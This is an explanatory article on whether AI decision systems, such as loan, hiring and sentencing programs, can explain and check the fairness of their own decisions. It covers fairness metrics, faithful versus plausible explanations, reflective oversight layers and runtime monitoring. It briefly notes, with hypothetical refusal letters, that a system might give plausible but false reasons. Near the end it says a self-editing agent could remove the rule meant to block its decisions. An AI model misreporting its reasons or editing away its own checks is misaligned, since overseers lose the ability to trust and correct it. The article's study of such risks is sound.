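# Can an AI system explain the fairness of its own decisions, and what does that mean for its autonomy?

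## What it means for a system to explain the fairness of its own decisions

Banks, employers and courts use computer programs to make decisions about people, or to make predictions that officials then act on. Many of these programs use machine learning, deriving their rules from records of past cases instead of following rules written by hand. Such a program can predict well even if its own developers cannot say why a particular case came out as it did. Researchers in explainable AI try to recover the reasons, while researchers in machine learning fairness try to define and measure discrimination. Some researchers want to combine the two in a single system that would report why it reached an output and whether that output treats people fairly.

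When a bank's program turns down a loan application, the applicant might ask it three things: why it refused, whether that was fair, and how it knows. A clear reason does not show that the decision was fair. The program might answer, "Your debts are too high for your income," while the bank overlooks the same debts when people of another religion apply. People tend to leave out the third question. Some part of the program may have examined the processing that led to the refusal, or the program may only have produced the sort of sentence that usually accompanies a refusal.

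Here, a *decision* is an output that settles something for a person, such as this refusal, and that person is the *decision subject*. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or religion, that law or ethics forbids as a basis for the decision.

### Judging one's own decisions and judging other people's acts

Recognising an unfair act in a written sentence is different from checking one's own decisions for fairness. In *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues (2022) built a system that does the first. It labels sentences such as "The boy hurt the girl" as fair or unfair. They reviewed psychology experiments to find what people weigh when they judge an act, chiefly responsibility, along with benefit and harm, and wrote short sentences to express each factor. A language model then turned all the sentences into vectors,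 lists of numbers that are close together when the sentences have similar meanings. The system labels a new sentence fair if its vector is closer to those of sentences like "it was beneficial" than to those of sentences like "it was harmful". On a list of test sentences, the simplest version scored 79.8 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy in classification, and the best version scored 100.

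That is a prediction of how people would judge someone else's act. The design does not test the fairness of the system's own labels. The system could label every sentence on the list correctly and still, on another list, label the same act unfair more often when a woman commits it, and the design would not detect the difference.

The bank's program needs information about how its own approvals are distributed across groups of applicants, and about what it would have decided for this applicant had the protected attribute been different. This is a different task from judging boys who hurt girls, and skill at one is poor evidence of skill at the other. A chatbot will readily agree that nobody should be refused a loan because of their religion, but its agreement is no sign that religion played no part in a refusal it has just issued.

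### Fairness between groups

Most definitions of fairness in machine learning compare groups. *Group fairness* means that some statistic of the decisions is equal across groups, but researchers disagree about which statistic it should be. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected attribute.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
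| Would repay a loan | 800 | 600 |
| Approved by the lender | 800 | 600 |
| Approved and repay | 720 | 540 |

No real lender could fill in the second row, because a lender can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. The example assumes this is known. The 800 people approved in group A are also not the same 800 who would repay, because the program approves some who default and refuses some who would have repaid.

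Ŷ = 1 means the program approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P(A | B) is the probability of A among applicants for whom B is true.

**Equal approval rates**, which the literature calls demographic parity, requires the same share of each group to get a loan:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A (80%) and 600 of 1,000 in group B (60%), so it fails a criterion of equal approval rates by twenty percentage points. That failure may not mean the lender is unfair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the criterion seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match, and this can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one of the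 groups. The criterion can also rule out perfectly accurate decisions. In this example, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, so a lender who approved exactly those people would fail by the same twenty points.

**Equal true positive rates** is the alternative that Hardt and colleagues propose, under the name equal opportunity. Among the people who would repay, the same share of each group must get a loan:

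P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

A perfect predictor always passes this test. A stricter version, equalized odds, adds the same demand for the people who would default.

**Equal precision**, or predictive parity, looks at the approved applicants and requires the same share of them to repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines fairness for the scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In these courts, a "positive" prediction means high risk and usually harms the defendant, whereas a positive prediction from a lender leads to a loan. The meaning of a false positive therefore depends on the setting.

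These measures can conflict when the groups repay at different rates, so answering only "yes, it was fair" leaves out which measure the program applied and who chose it. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A program can compute all three rates but cannot determine from them which measure the bank owes its applicants.

These measures of group fairness depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership, so an outside auditor with the same records can compute them as well as the system can, without examining the program. Each measure is a rate over a whole population of decisions, whereas an applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" is asking about one. A system with a complete record of how it handled one file, but no record of the others, could not assess the group fairness of its decisions.

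### The same applicant in a different group

Approval rates are of little use to a person who was denied a loan. Hardt and colleagues also prove that their kind of statistical test cannot distinguish between two situations that have different causes but identical statistics, even though people might well judge them differently.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore start from the individual and from causes. On their definition a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, with G in place of their letter for the protected attribute:

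P(Ŷ<sub>G←g</sub>(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ<sub>G←g′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, G = g)

X stands for the recorded facts about the applicant, and U for background factors that no one recorded. The subscript G←g′ means that the group is set to g′ and everything that depends on it changes accordingly. The equation has to hold for every possible decision y and every other group g′. To check this, one first estimates the applicant's unrecorded factors from the file, then changes the group, recalculates everything that depends on it, and runs the prediction again.

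The recalculation is the most important step, as a car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues shows. In it, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges people of that race, even though it never asks about race. Leaving the protected attribute off the form, which the literature calls fairness through unawareness, doesn't prevent this when other facts carry the same information. In a simple linear model, the remedy is to include race, so that the model can separate the part of the colour preference that reflects aggression from the part that reflects race.

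A simpler test is to change only the race field and keep everything else the same. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes a similar measure called the "Unfairness Score", which is the fraction of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic information changed and all other factors stayed fixed. This test would find nothing wrong with the insurer that ignores race, because the price depends on the car's colour, which stays red. The full definition also takes into account what car the person would have driven if their race were different.

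To say whether it would have made the same decision had an applicant been born into another group, a system needs a causal model of society that predicts how her school, salary and address would have differed. There is no agreed model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one must first choose which alternative worlds to consider, and on what basis they count as close to the actual one. Silva (2024), who helped propose the definition of counterfactual fairness, shows in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that different causal models can fit the same data, and even agree about the result of every experiment, yet disagree about which predictors are counterfactually fair. If a predictor has equal approval rates across groups but ignores counterfactual assumptions, a critic can always construct a causal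 model that explains the data and under which the predictor is unfair. Silva is disputing a claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates, but the argument also bears on any system that reports it would have decided the same, since that report can be no more reliable than the causal model behind it.

The definitions also conflict in the lender's case. Hardt and colleagues treat repayment as the truth that a good lender tries to predict. Kusner and colleagues point out that a prejudiced employer can deny a qualified person a job, that being out of work can lead to a default, and that the default then enters the data as a plain fact. In their view, even an exact forecast of who will default can be unfair. The program cannot compute which view is right, because that depends on whether a lender is responsible only for its own conduct or should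 also avoid passing on the injustice of others.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the applicant's postcode tipped the decision, but the program's refusal letter gives high debts as the reason. The applicant does have high debts, and so believes the letter. This explanation is *plausible* but not *faithful*, because the debts did not tip the decision. A letter that gave the postcode as the reason would be faithful, but the applicant would very likely find it absurd.

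This form of the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on programs that process language. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached might take the explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to look further.

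Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Checking whether users perform better with explanations does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

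A more direct test is erasure, which means removing the factor that the explanation cites and checking whether the decision changes. If the refusal stands after someone deletes the debts from the file, that is evidence against the letter's explanation, but not proof, because an applicant can have two sufficient grounds for refusal at once. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to drop the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. Any account short enough to read leaves out some of the process, so it is more useful to ask how faithful the account is and for which cases.

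A *self-explanation*, which comes from the same system that made the decision, deserves no special credit for its source. Jacovi and Goldberg hold models that supposedly explain themselves by design to the same tests as any other model, and a program that writes its own refusal letters should face those tests too. An explanation can also be faithful when the decision is unfair. The postcode letter would accurately describe a decision that may well be discriminatory, which is why an applicant would want it.

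### Reflection

A program could give faithful reasons for its decisions and still refuse the wrong people for years. *Reflection* also requires the system to examine its own decisions or reasoning and be able to change them as a result. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, describe a process that monitors what the system is about to do, evaluates it in its wider context and can block it. They cite Amazon's recruiting tool as a cautionary case, because it learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender for technical jobs. Recruiters doing the same work could at least have asked themselves whether their choices were right, but the tool had no way to evaluate its own choices and so could not stop or correct itself.

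Popular explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP approximate a finished model from outside. Lewis and Sarkadi write that this is at most reflection by people, not by the system.

The applicant's question "how do you know?" calls for *introspection*, which is narrower than a faithful explanation because the internal process being reported must itself cause the accurate self-report. A program trained on many texts about banking might correctly guess that debt was the reason for a refusal. Its explanation would be faithful, but it would not know the reason in the sense the applicant meant, because the guess came from general knowledge about banking.

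### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous when it acts without human control. The bank's program has this kind of autonomy, *independence*, if it approves and refuses applications overnight with no loan officer on duty. Philosophers more often mean *self-government*, acting on reasons that one can examine and endorse. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) gives the example of a household robot whose owner asks why it hasn't done the dishes. The robot replies that its joints have begun to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it has a protective coating. Hooker argues that if the owner can routinely have such exchanges with the robot, the owner can rationally regard it as an agent, even while knowing exactly how its software works. The bank's program may be unable to give such reasons, even though it runs independently.

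On Hooker's account, which has roots in Kant, a machine's behaviour is autonomous only if we can also explain it by reasons the machine itself gives. The ability to answer "why did you refuse me?" would then be part of what makes a machine autonomous. Hooker requires those reasons to be coherent and reasonably attributable to the machine. It is less clear whether meeting these requirements makes an explanation faithful. A fluent but false letter about debts might meet them, at least until somebody ran the erasure test.

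The other link between explanation and autonomy is the duty to give reasons. Suppose that law or ethics demands *explicability*, meaning that someone must be able to give understandable reasons for every automated decision. A program that cannot supply those reasons would then have to leave the decision to a person, however accurate its predictions, and so would be less independent. Both links could hold at once because they concern different kinds of autonomy. For example, a bank's program might come closer to governing itself and still have fewer loans to decide alone.

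## Designs for systems that reflect on their own decisions

A program that reflects on its decisions must be able to tell a fair decision from an unfair one and act on the difference. Two projects from 2021 produced systems that take a short description of an act and return a moral verdict, but neither system applies its verdicts to its own behaviour.

### Verdicts on other people's acts

Izzidien (2021), in *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations*, measured fairness by arithmetic on word vectors, a year before the sentence-level system that labelled "The boy hurt the girl". Word vectors come from counts of which words occur near one another in a very large body of text. In such text "slur" tends to appear near words for pain and punishment, and "thank" near words for joy and reward. Izzidien combined four pairs of opposites into one vector:

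FairVec = (responsibility − irresponsibility) + (joy − pain) + (beneficial − harmful) + (liberty − prison)

A verb with the vector v gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between v and FairVec:

score(v) = (v · FairVec) / (|v| |FairVec|)

The method labels a verb fair if its score is above zero and unfair if its score is below zero. It needs no training on labelled examples. On 188 verbs that other researchers had sorted into things to do and things not to do, its F1 score was 95.7 out of 100, which rose to 97.0 when Izzidien replaced "joy" with "joyous".

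The method mistakenly rated "destroy" as slightly fair and "nuzzle" as slightly unfair. It rated "gangrene" as the most unfair word on the list, well ahead of "murder". Replacing "joy" with "joyous" moved "murder" up the ranking, and Izzidien acknowledges that this raises the question of who should choose the wording. The scores also correlated at 0.71 with those of an ordinary sentiment program, which rates only how positive a word is, so the method may largely be measuring pleasantness.

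Izzidien scored whole sentences by adding up the vectors of their words. "Boy kick baby" scores as unfair, but "boy kick baby happily" scores as fair. Addition also ignores word order, so a court that jails a criminal gets the same score as a criminal who jails a court.

Delphi handles context much better. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained this language model on 1.7 million judgments that paid online workers made about everyday situations. A user types a situation, and Delphi answers with yes, no or a short phrase. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On judgments held back from training, it agreed with the workers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI.

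The workers were mostly educated white Americans, and the researchers later tested what Delphi had learned from them. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Everybody has these rights, so the researchers counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with 6.07% of those about people of a particular economic status, such as the poor or the homeless. After the researchers collected new judgments on questions that Delphi had answered badly in a public demonstration and retrained the model, the error rate fell to 0.7%.

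People did all the reflecting in that episode. They suspected a bias, designed a test for it and chose the remedy, while Delphi only supplied answers. If a bank installed Delphi next to its loan program, the loan program's decisions would stay the same. Agreement with human verdicts is also weak evidence of moral reasoning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They warn that tests that mostly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones on curated scenarios may miss the reasoning models need in real use.

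An experimental version, Delphi-Hybrid, comes closer to reflection because it checks its own verdicts against one another and can change the result. It breaks a situation into parts and paraphrases, and collects a verdict on each from Delphi and from ten written moral principles. It then marks where one verdict contradicts or follows from another. A solver searches for the set of verdicts that breaks as few of these logical links as possible, and the final answer comes from that set. However, the system still examines somebody else's conduct, and the consistency check would not reveal a tendency to judge poor people's rights differently if the verdicts were consistently prejudiced.

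### A layer that can block a decision

A system needs access to its decisions before they take effect if it is to reflect on its own conduct. Lewis and Sarkadi start from a standard textbook design for a learning agent. Sensors bring in information, one component chooses an action, a critic compares the results with a fixed standard, and a learning component adjusts the choices. Such an agent can get better at its task, but no part of it evaluates the standard. Lewis and Sarkadi therefore add a reflective layer, separate from the layer that acts. It holds models of the agent, other people and the prevailing norms, and a process that reasons about them.

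The reflective layer's simplest job has been compared to the inner sign that Socrates described, which never told him what to do but sometimes held him back. In a bank, for example, the acting layer might propose to refuse an applicant. Before the bank sent the refusal, the reflective layer would work out its likely consequences and compare them with a stored set of norms. It would then either release the decision or block it and call for an alternative. If the norms changed, the bank could update the reflective layer without first retraining the model that assesses applicants.

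Lewis and Sarkadi sort reflective agents into four tiers, and each tier keeps the abilities of the ones before it. The right-hand column applies each tier to the bank's program.

| Tier | What it adds | What a loan program could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models of itself and others, what-if reasoning, and the power to block an action | Hold back a refusal that depends on the applicant's religion |
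| 2 | Learning new models from experience | Pick up a new lending rule, or notice that its picture of applicants is out of date |
| 3 | Proposing several courses of action and testing them internally | Weigh a smaller loan, a request for more documents or a referral to a loan officer |
| 4 | Re-representing its existing models in new ways | Find two lending norms that conflict and restate them so that they fit together |

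A tier 1 agent can block a bad decision but does not learn to stop proposing it. Agents gain that ability at tier 3, where one of the loops reports blocked actions to the learning component. Another loop lets the agent consider whether a different measure of success would better serve its higher-level goals.

### What Amazon's recruiting tool lacked

Lewis and Sarkadi's main example of a system without a reflective layer is Amazon's recruiting tool. Dastin's (2018) news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, gives enough detail to work out what such a layer would have needed. From 2014 an Amazon team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's",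 as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

Lewis and Sarkadi write that Amazon put this system into practice. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the system to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the system's recommendations.

If the team had added a tier 1 layer, it could have caught the word "women's" fairly easily. Before issuing a rating, the layer could have run the résumé through the model again with that word removed. If the chess captain got three stars with the word and four without it, the comparison would have shown that the word lowered her rating by one star. To block the rating, the layer would also have needed a norm that gender must not lower a rating and the information that "women's" indicates gender, both from outside the model.

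Bias in the verbs would have been much harder for the layer to detect. According to one of Dastin's sources, the technology favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés. Rerunning a résumé with a different verb would show that the verb affected the rating, but not that it stood in for gender. To show that, the layer would have needed ratings for many candidates, along with each candidate's gender or a good estimate of it. The description of tier 1 doesn't guarantee such a record. Someone on the team would also have had to foresee that the choice of verbs could lead to discrimination, and a team that foresaw this could have compared the ratings itself.

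Amazon's staff did some of this work. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral, and it edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally. Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the programs would not sort people in other discriminatory ways. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. A blocking layer might have caught the gender bias sooner, but it could not have saved the project, because the tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

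### Reflection shared between a person and a machine

In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) propose a design in which a person and an AI agent reflect together. If the AI adapts on its own, they argue, the people responsible for it will probably lose their moral understanding of what it does.

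The agent's share of the work follows a control loop that engineers devised for computer systems that manage themselves. A manager program *monitors* some component, such as a server, *analyzes* the readings, *plans* a change and *executes* it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at every step. The purpose of the original loop was to relieve people of this work. Jonker and colleagues bring people back in wherever a step has moral implications:

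- **Monitor.** The agent calculates measures of fairness and reports them, and the person adds what the agent cannot observe. Either can raise an alarm.
- **Analyze.** The two explain the problem to each other, in a conversation that may take several rounds of questions.
- **Plan.** They discuss what to change, who will change it and how to check the change afterwards. They log their reasons, and the final agreement has to come from the person.
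- **Execute.** They carry out the plan and watch its effects, which may start the loop again.

The store of knowledge follows a method from moral philosophy. John Rawls, whose work also inspired Delphi, proposed that people compare their judgments about particular cases with their general principles, and where the two clash, keep revising one or the other until they fit. The result is a *reflective equilibrium*. It is *wide* if people also bring in background theories from science and philosophy that independently support the judgments and principles. For example, a loan officer might feel sure that refusing a certain nurse is wrong, but also believe that a bank should lend only to people who will repay. After considering a theory of how past discrimination leads to present defaults, the officer might change the principle and keep the judgment.

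Delphi covers only the part of this method that starts from people's judgments, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Jonker and colleagues want all three elements in the knowledge base. Principles can be rules or numerical indicators, and judgments can be a dataset of decisions that people have found acceptable. Background theories can describe the limits on how people and agents process information. Even with all three elements, the method does not provide an algorithm for moral decisions, which is one reason the design needs a person.

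### Fairness in a negotiation

Jonker and colleagues give the example of an imaginary program, the Reflective Pocket Negotiator, whose user wants to be fair to the other party in a negotiation. The program offers three principles. *Equity* makes each side's gain proportional to what it has invested, *equality* gives both sides comparable outcomes, and *need* gives more to the side that needs more. The user, who is better off than the other party, chooses need.

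The program already estimates how much each possible deal is worth to each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a graph with one axis per party, deals of equal value to both lie along the diagonal. The best of these for both parties is the *egalitarian point*, which is the deal that gives the worse-off party as much as possible:

EP = argmax<sub>a ∈ F</sub> min<sub>p</sub> u<sub>p</sub>(a)

Here u<sub>p</sub>(a) is the value of deal a to party p, and F is the set of deals that neither party can improve on without making the other worse off. Suppose F contains three deals, worth (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.8) to the user and the other party. The egalitarian point is (0.7, 0.7). A user who cares about need might prefer (0.5, 0.8), which favours the other party. The program draws a second line through deals like that one and rotates the graph so that bidding strategies designed for equality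 now aim at need.

The user makes a generous offer, and the other party rejects it. The agent's monitoring suggests that the other party's bids aim at equal value for both sides. The agent reports this to the user, citing the rejected offer as evidence. The user's bids satisfy the principle the user chose but breach the one the other party seems to hold. The agent does not decide which principle should take priority. The user talks to the other party, learns that an unequal deal is unacceptable, and realises that the offer has hurt the other party's pride. The user then suggests adding a side job for the other party to do. If that job is worth 0.3 to the user and takes no value from the other party, the deal worth (0.5, 0.8) becomes worth (0.8, 0.8), and need and equality no longer conflict.

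The agent helps here because the user might not have spotted the pattern in the bids. But it would have missed the hurt pride, since it has no access to the conversation. Its figures also depend on estimates of the other party's preferences, which negotiators often hide or misstate. It is also unclear when to check for fairness, because an unfair opening bid may do no harm if the final deal is fair. Jonker and colleagues think a person is still the better judge of when a negotiation is about to end.

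### Who has the final say

The two designs would affect a bank's program in opposite ways. With Lewis and Sarkadi's governance loop, the program could stop itself when no loan officer was on duty. It would keep its independence, and the bank might let it handle more cases alone. It would also become somewhat more self-governing, since it would check its actions against norms and, at tier 4, revise its models of those norms. People would still set its higher-level goals, and Lewis and Sarkadi insist that such a system does not take over people's responsibility.

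The design from Jonker and colleagues would require the program to bring in a person whenever a moral value is at stake, deliberately making the program less independent. They treat autonomy as something the person and the agent achieve together, and do not try to make the machine autonomous in either sense.

That choice depends on people staying attentive. Jonker and colleagues themselves mention fraud detection programs that go through thousands of records every second, and people who lose focus because a system rarely needs their moral judgment. A loan officer with the final say over ten thousand refusals may end up confirming whatever appears on the screen. In the other design, blocking a decision is also a decision about a person, so if the reflective layer held up applications from one group more often than from another, somebody would have to check that layer for fairness too.

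A bank could combine the two by letting the program block its own decisions and having a person settle the blocked cases. Lewis and Sarkadi allow for this, since a tier 3 agent's options include safe ways to disengage from a problem. Where the law requires human oversight, the bank may have to leave these cases to a person.

### No results, and no agreed norms

Neither design comes with measurements, so it is unknown how many unfair decisions either would catch or how many fair ones it would delay. Lewis and Sarkadi present a sketch and list the working details of their loops as open research problems. The Reflective Pocket Negotiator extends a real program, the Pocket Negotiator, but its fairness functions are hypothetical.

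Parts of these designs have been tried in practice. Lewis and Sarkadi borrow their governance loop from work on robots that simulate the consequences of an action before taking it. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi in a similar way for text. A language model proposed sentences for a story, and Delphi picked the most morally positive ones. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for positive social content than the strongest alternatives, with no loss in language quality. One system can therefore measurably change another's output by screening it against a model of norms, but it cannot check group fairness if it evaluates only one item at a time.

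Both designs also depend on a model of norms, and the choice of norm can determine the outcome. In the earlier example, a reflective layer that required equal approval rates would intervene against the lender, but one that required equal true positive rates would not, because the lender approved 90% of the people who would repay in each group (720 of 800 and 540 of 600).

Lewis and Sarkadi treat modelling norms as a research challenge, and call for participatory methods that capture people's values and respect the different ways people interpret them. In Jonker and colleagues' example, the user picks one principle and the other party holds to another. A system that gives moral verdicts, like Delphi, could supply the norms with little effort, but the reflective layer would then inherit the prejudices of the people whose judgments it was built on.

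### Reflection in language-model agents

A language model can comment on its own earlier reasoning and change course, because it produces text piece by piece and takes each piece back in as input. Lewis and Sarkadi wrote in 2023 that a feed-forward neural network, in which signals pass once from input to output, has no capability for reflection in itself, but this view soon became outdated. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models such as DeepSeek-R1 began to show reflective behaviour after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, although their developers had not explicitly trained them to reflect.

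Other developers add reflection from outside, much like Lewis and Sarkadi's separate layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Reflexion, a popular design by Shinn and colleagues that gives a language-model agent short-term and long-term memory. *PreFlect* (2026) comes especially close to the governance loop. Whenever the main agent produces a plan, a second agent, the reflector, receives the task, the plan, the available tools and a summary of past actions. If it finds a critical error, it revises the plan before the main agent acts.

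PreFlect's reflector looks for planning errors. According to *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), most frameworks of this kind prompt the model to check whether its planned actions are correct. A bank could in principle replace the list of planning errors with a list of lending norms, which would give it something very like a tier 1 agent. But the reflector runs on the same language model as the planner, so a prejudice in that model could affect both the plan and the review. Only experiments can show whether a model corrects its own unfair decisions. Reflection can also make a system less stable. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a self-reflective agent may oscillate because its target keeps changing, and advises developers to get the basic agent working reliably first.

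Some researchers prefer to leave reflection to people. *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes language models as fluent but unable to introspect, and proposes a cycle in which a person frames the problem, the model puts it into words, and the person reflects on the result. Like the negotiation program, this proposal has not yet been implemented or validated.

Agents that rewrite their own instructions go furthest in the other direction. *Autoreflection*, by the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026; not the Lewis of the four tiers), studies agents whose identity, memory and dispositions sit in files that they load and edit each time they run. Such an agent can describe its own limits, draw conclusions from the description and write them back into its configuration. Lewis argues that explaining this doesn't require assuming that the agent has a self or is conscious. For a bank,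 it would matter more which files the agent may edit, because an agent that can edit the lending norms could remove the rule meant to block its decision.

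## How a system can measure and trace unfairness in its decisions

A lender that approves 60% of applicants from group B and one that approves 95% both refuse some of them, so the bank's program needs a log of many decisions to report on fairness between groups. The log must also contain each applicant's group and, for most measures, what happened to the loan.

### What the program has to record

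A lender can compute some measures much sooner than others.

| Measure | What the log must contain | When a lender can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | Decision and group | At once |
| Precision | The same, plus whether approved applicants repaid | After the loans have run their course |
| True and false positive rates | The same, plus whether refused applicants would have repaid | Only if it also lends to people it would normally refuse |

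Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers usually assume the true outcome is known whatever the system decides. In the standard lending example, the bank is assumed to learn whether an applicant would have repaid even if it refuses the loan. A real bank could get some of this information by lending to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise reject, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

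The applicant's group may also be missing because the bank never asks about religion, or the law forbids it to ask. The program then cannot compute any of these rates by religion, although religion may still affect its decisions through postcode or other facts. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, propose public registers that would show how strongly each input influences a system's decisions. If postcode heavily influenced a hiring system, that might suggest indirect discrimination by race. They write that to confirm it, outside auditors would need to examine the training process and check whether the model had learned to use related facts as stand-ins for race.

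The bank could guess each applicant's group from a name or an address, but wrong guesses distort the result. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the bank guesses wrongly for one applicant in five, regardless of the decision. The people it labels A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%, and the rate for those it labels B is 64%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points, although the true gap is 20.

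### Two true answers about one lender

Even a complete log does not give a single answer about fairness. Chouldechova derives, in a few steps, an equation that relates the measures. In a group of N applicants, the *base rate* p is the share who would repay. TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan), and PPV is the precision.

1. The number of approved applicants who repay is TP = N × p × TPR.
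2. Precision is PPV = TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of approved applicants who default. Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The group contains N × (1 − p) would-be defaulters, so FPR = FP / (N × (1 − p)).

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For the lender described earlier, precision and the true positive rate are both 0.90 in each group, so only the first factor differs:

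- Group A: (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) × 0.9 = 0.40
- Group B: (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) × 0.9 = 0.15

The counts agree. In group A the lender approves 80 of the 200 people who would default, and in group B 60 of 400.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Approval rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The program could truthfully report that it is fair, citing the first two rows, or that it is unfair, citing the last two. An applicant who would default is more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

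Adjusting the program would only shift the inequality from one measure to another. The lender could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.40 by approving another 100 people who would default, but precision in group B would then fall from 0.90 to 0.77. Leaving aside trivial cases, precision and both error rates can match across groups only if the groups repay at the same rate or the program never approves a defaulter.

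The same arithmetic lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova shows that when reoffending rates differ this much, a tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates, so ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures could both be right.

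The harm depends on what a court does with the rating. If a high-risk rating added twelve months to a sentence, and the false positive rates of two groups differed by 25 percentage points, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of three months longer in one group than in the other. If the rating led to an offer of drug treatment, the same gap might count as a benefit.

### Monitoring during operation

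Auditors often find a disparity years after the decisions were made. In runtime monitoring, a small program runs alongside the decision system and updates its estimate of the disparity after every case. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that need no access to the system's inner workings. Each estimate they produce is an interval that should contain the true gap between the groups. In experiments on bank lending and college admissions, an update took less than a millisecond.

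The simplest monitor, which Cano and colleagues describe, keeps a count t of the applicants from a group and a running approval rate R. When the next applicant arrives, x is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the monitor computes:

R<sub>t</sub> = (x<sub>t</sub> + (t − 1) × R<sub>t−1</sub>) / t

If the program has approved 59 of 99 applicants from group B and approves the hundredth, R rises from 0.596 to 0.600. As a description of the past, this number is exact. It is only an estimate of the program's underlying tendency to approve people from group B, and for that the monitor adds a margin of error on each side:

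ε<sub>t</sub> = √( ln(2/δ) / 2t )

Here δ is the probability of error that the bank will accept. With δ = 0.05, the margin after a single decision is 1.36. The scale only runs from 0 to 1, so after a single refusal the interval still includes every possible value.

To get an interval for the gap, the monitor computes one for each group and subtracts, taking the lowest value for A minus the highest for B, and then the reverse. Either interval could be wrong, so the accepted error has to be divided between them, 0.025 each. If the observed rates stay at 80% and 60%, the results are:

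| Applicants in each group | Margin for each group | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

A sample of 100 applicants from each group is too small to rule out equal treatment, but after 1,000 from each, the program can report a gap of at least ten points.

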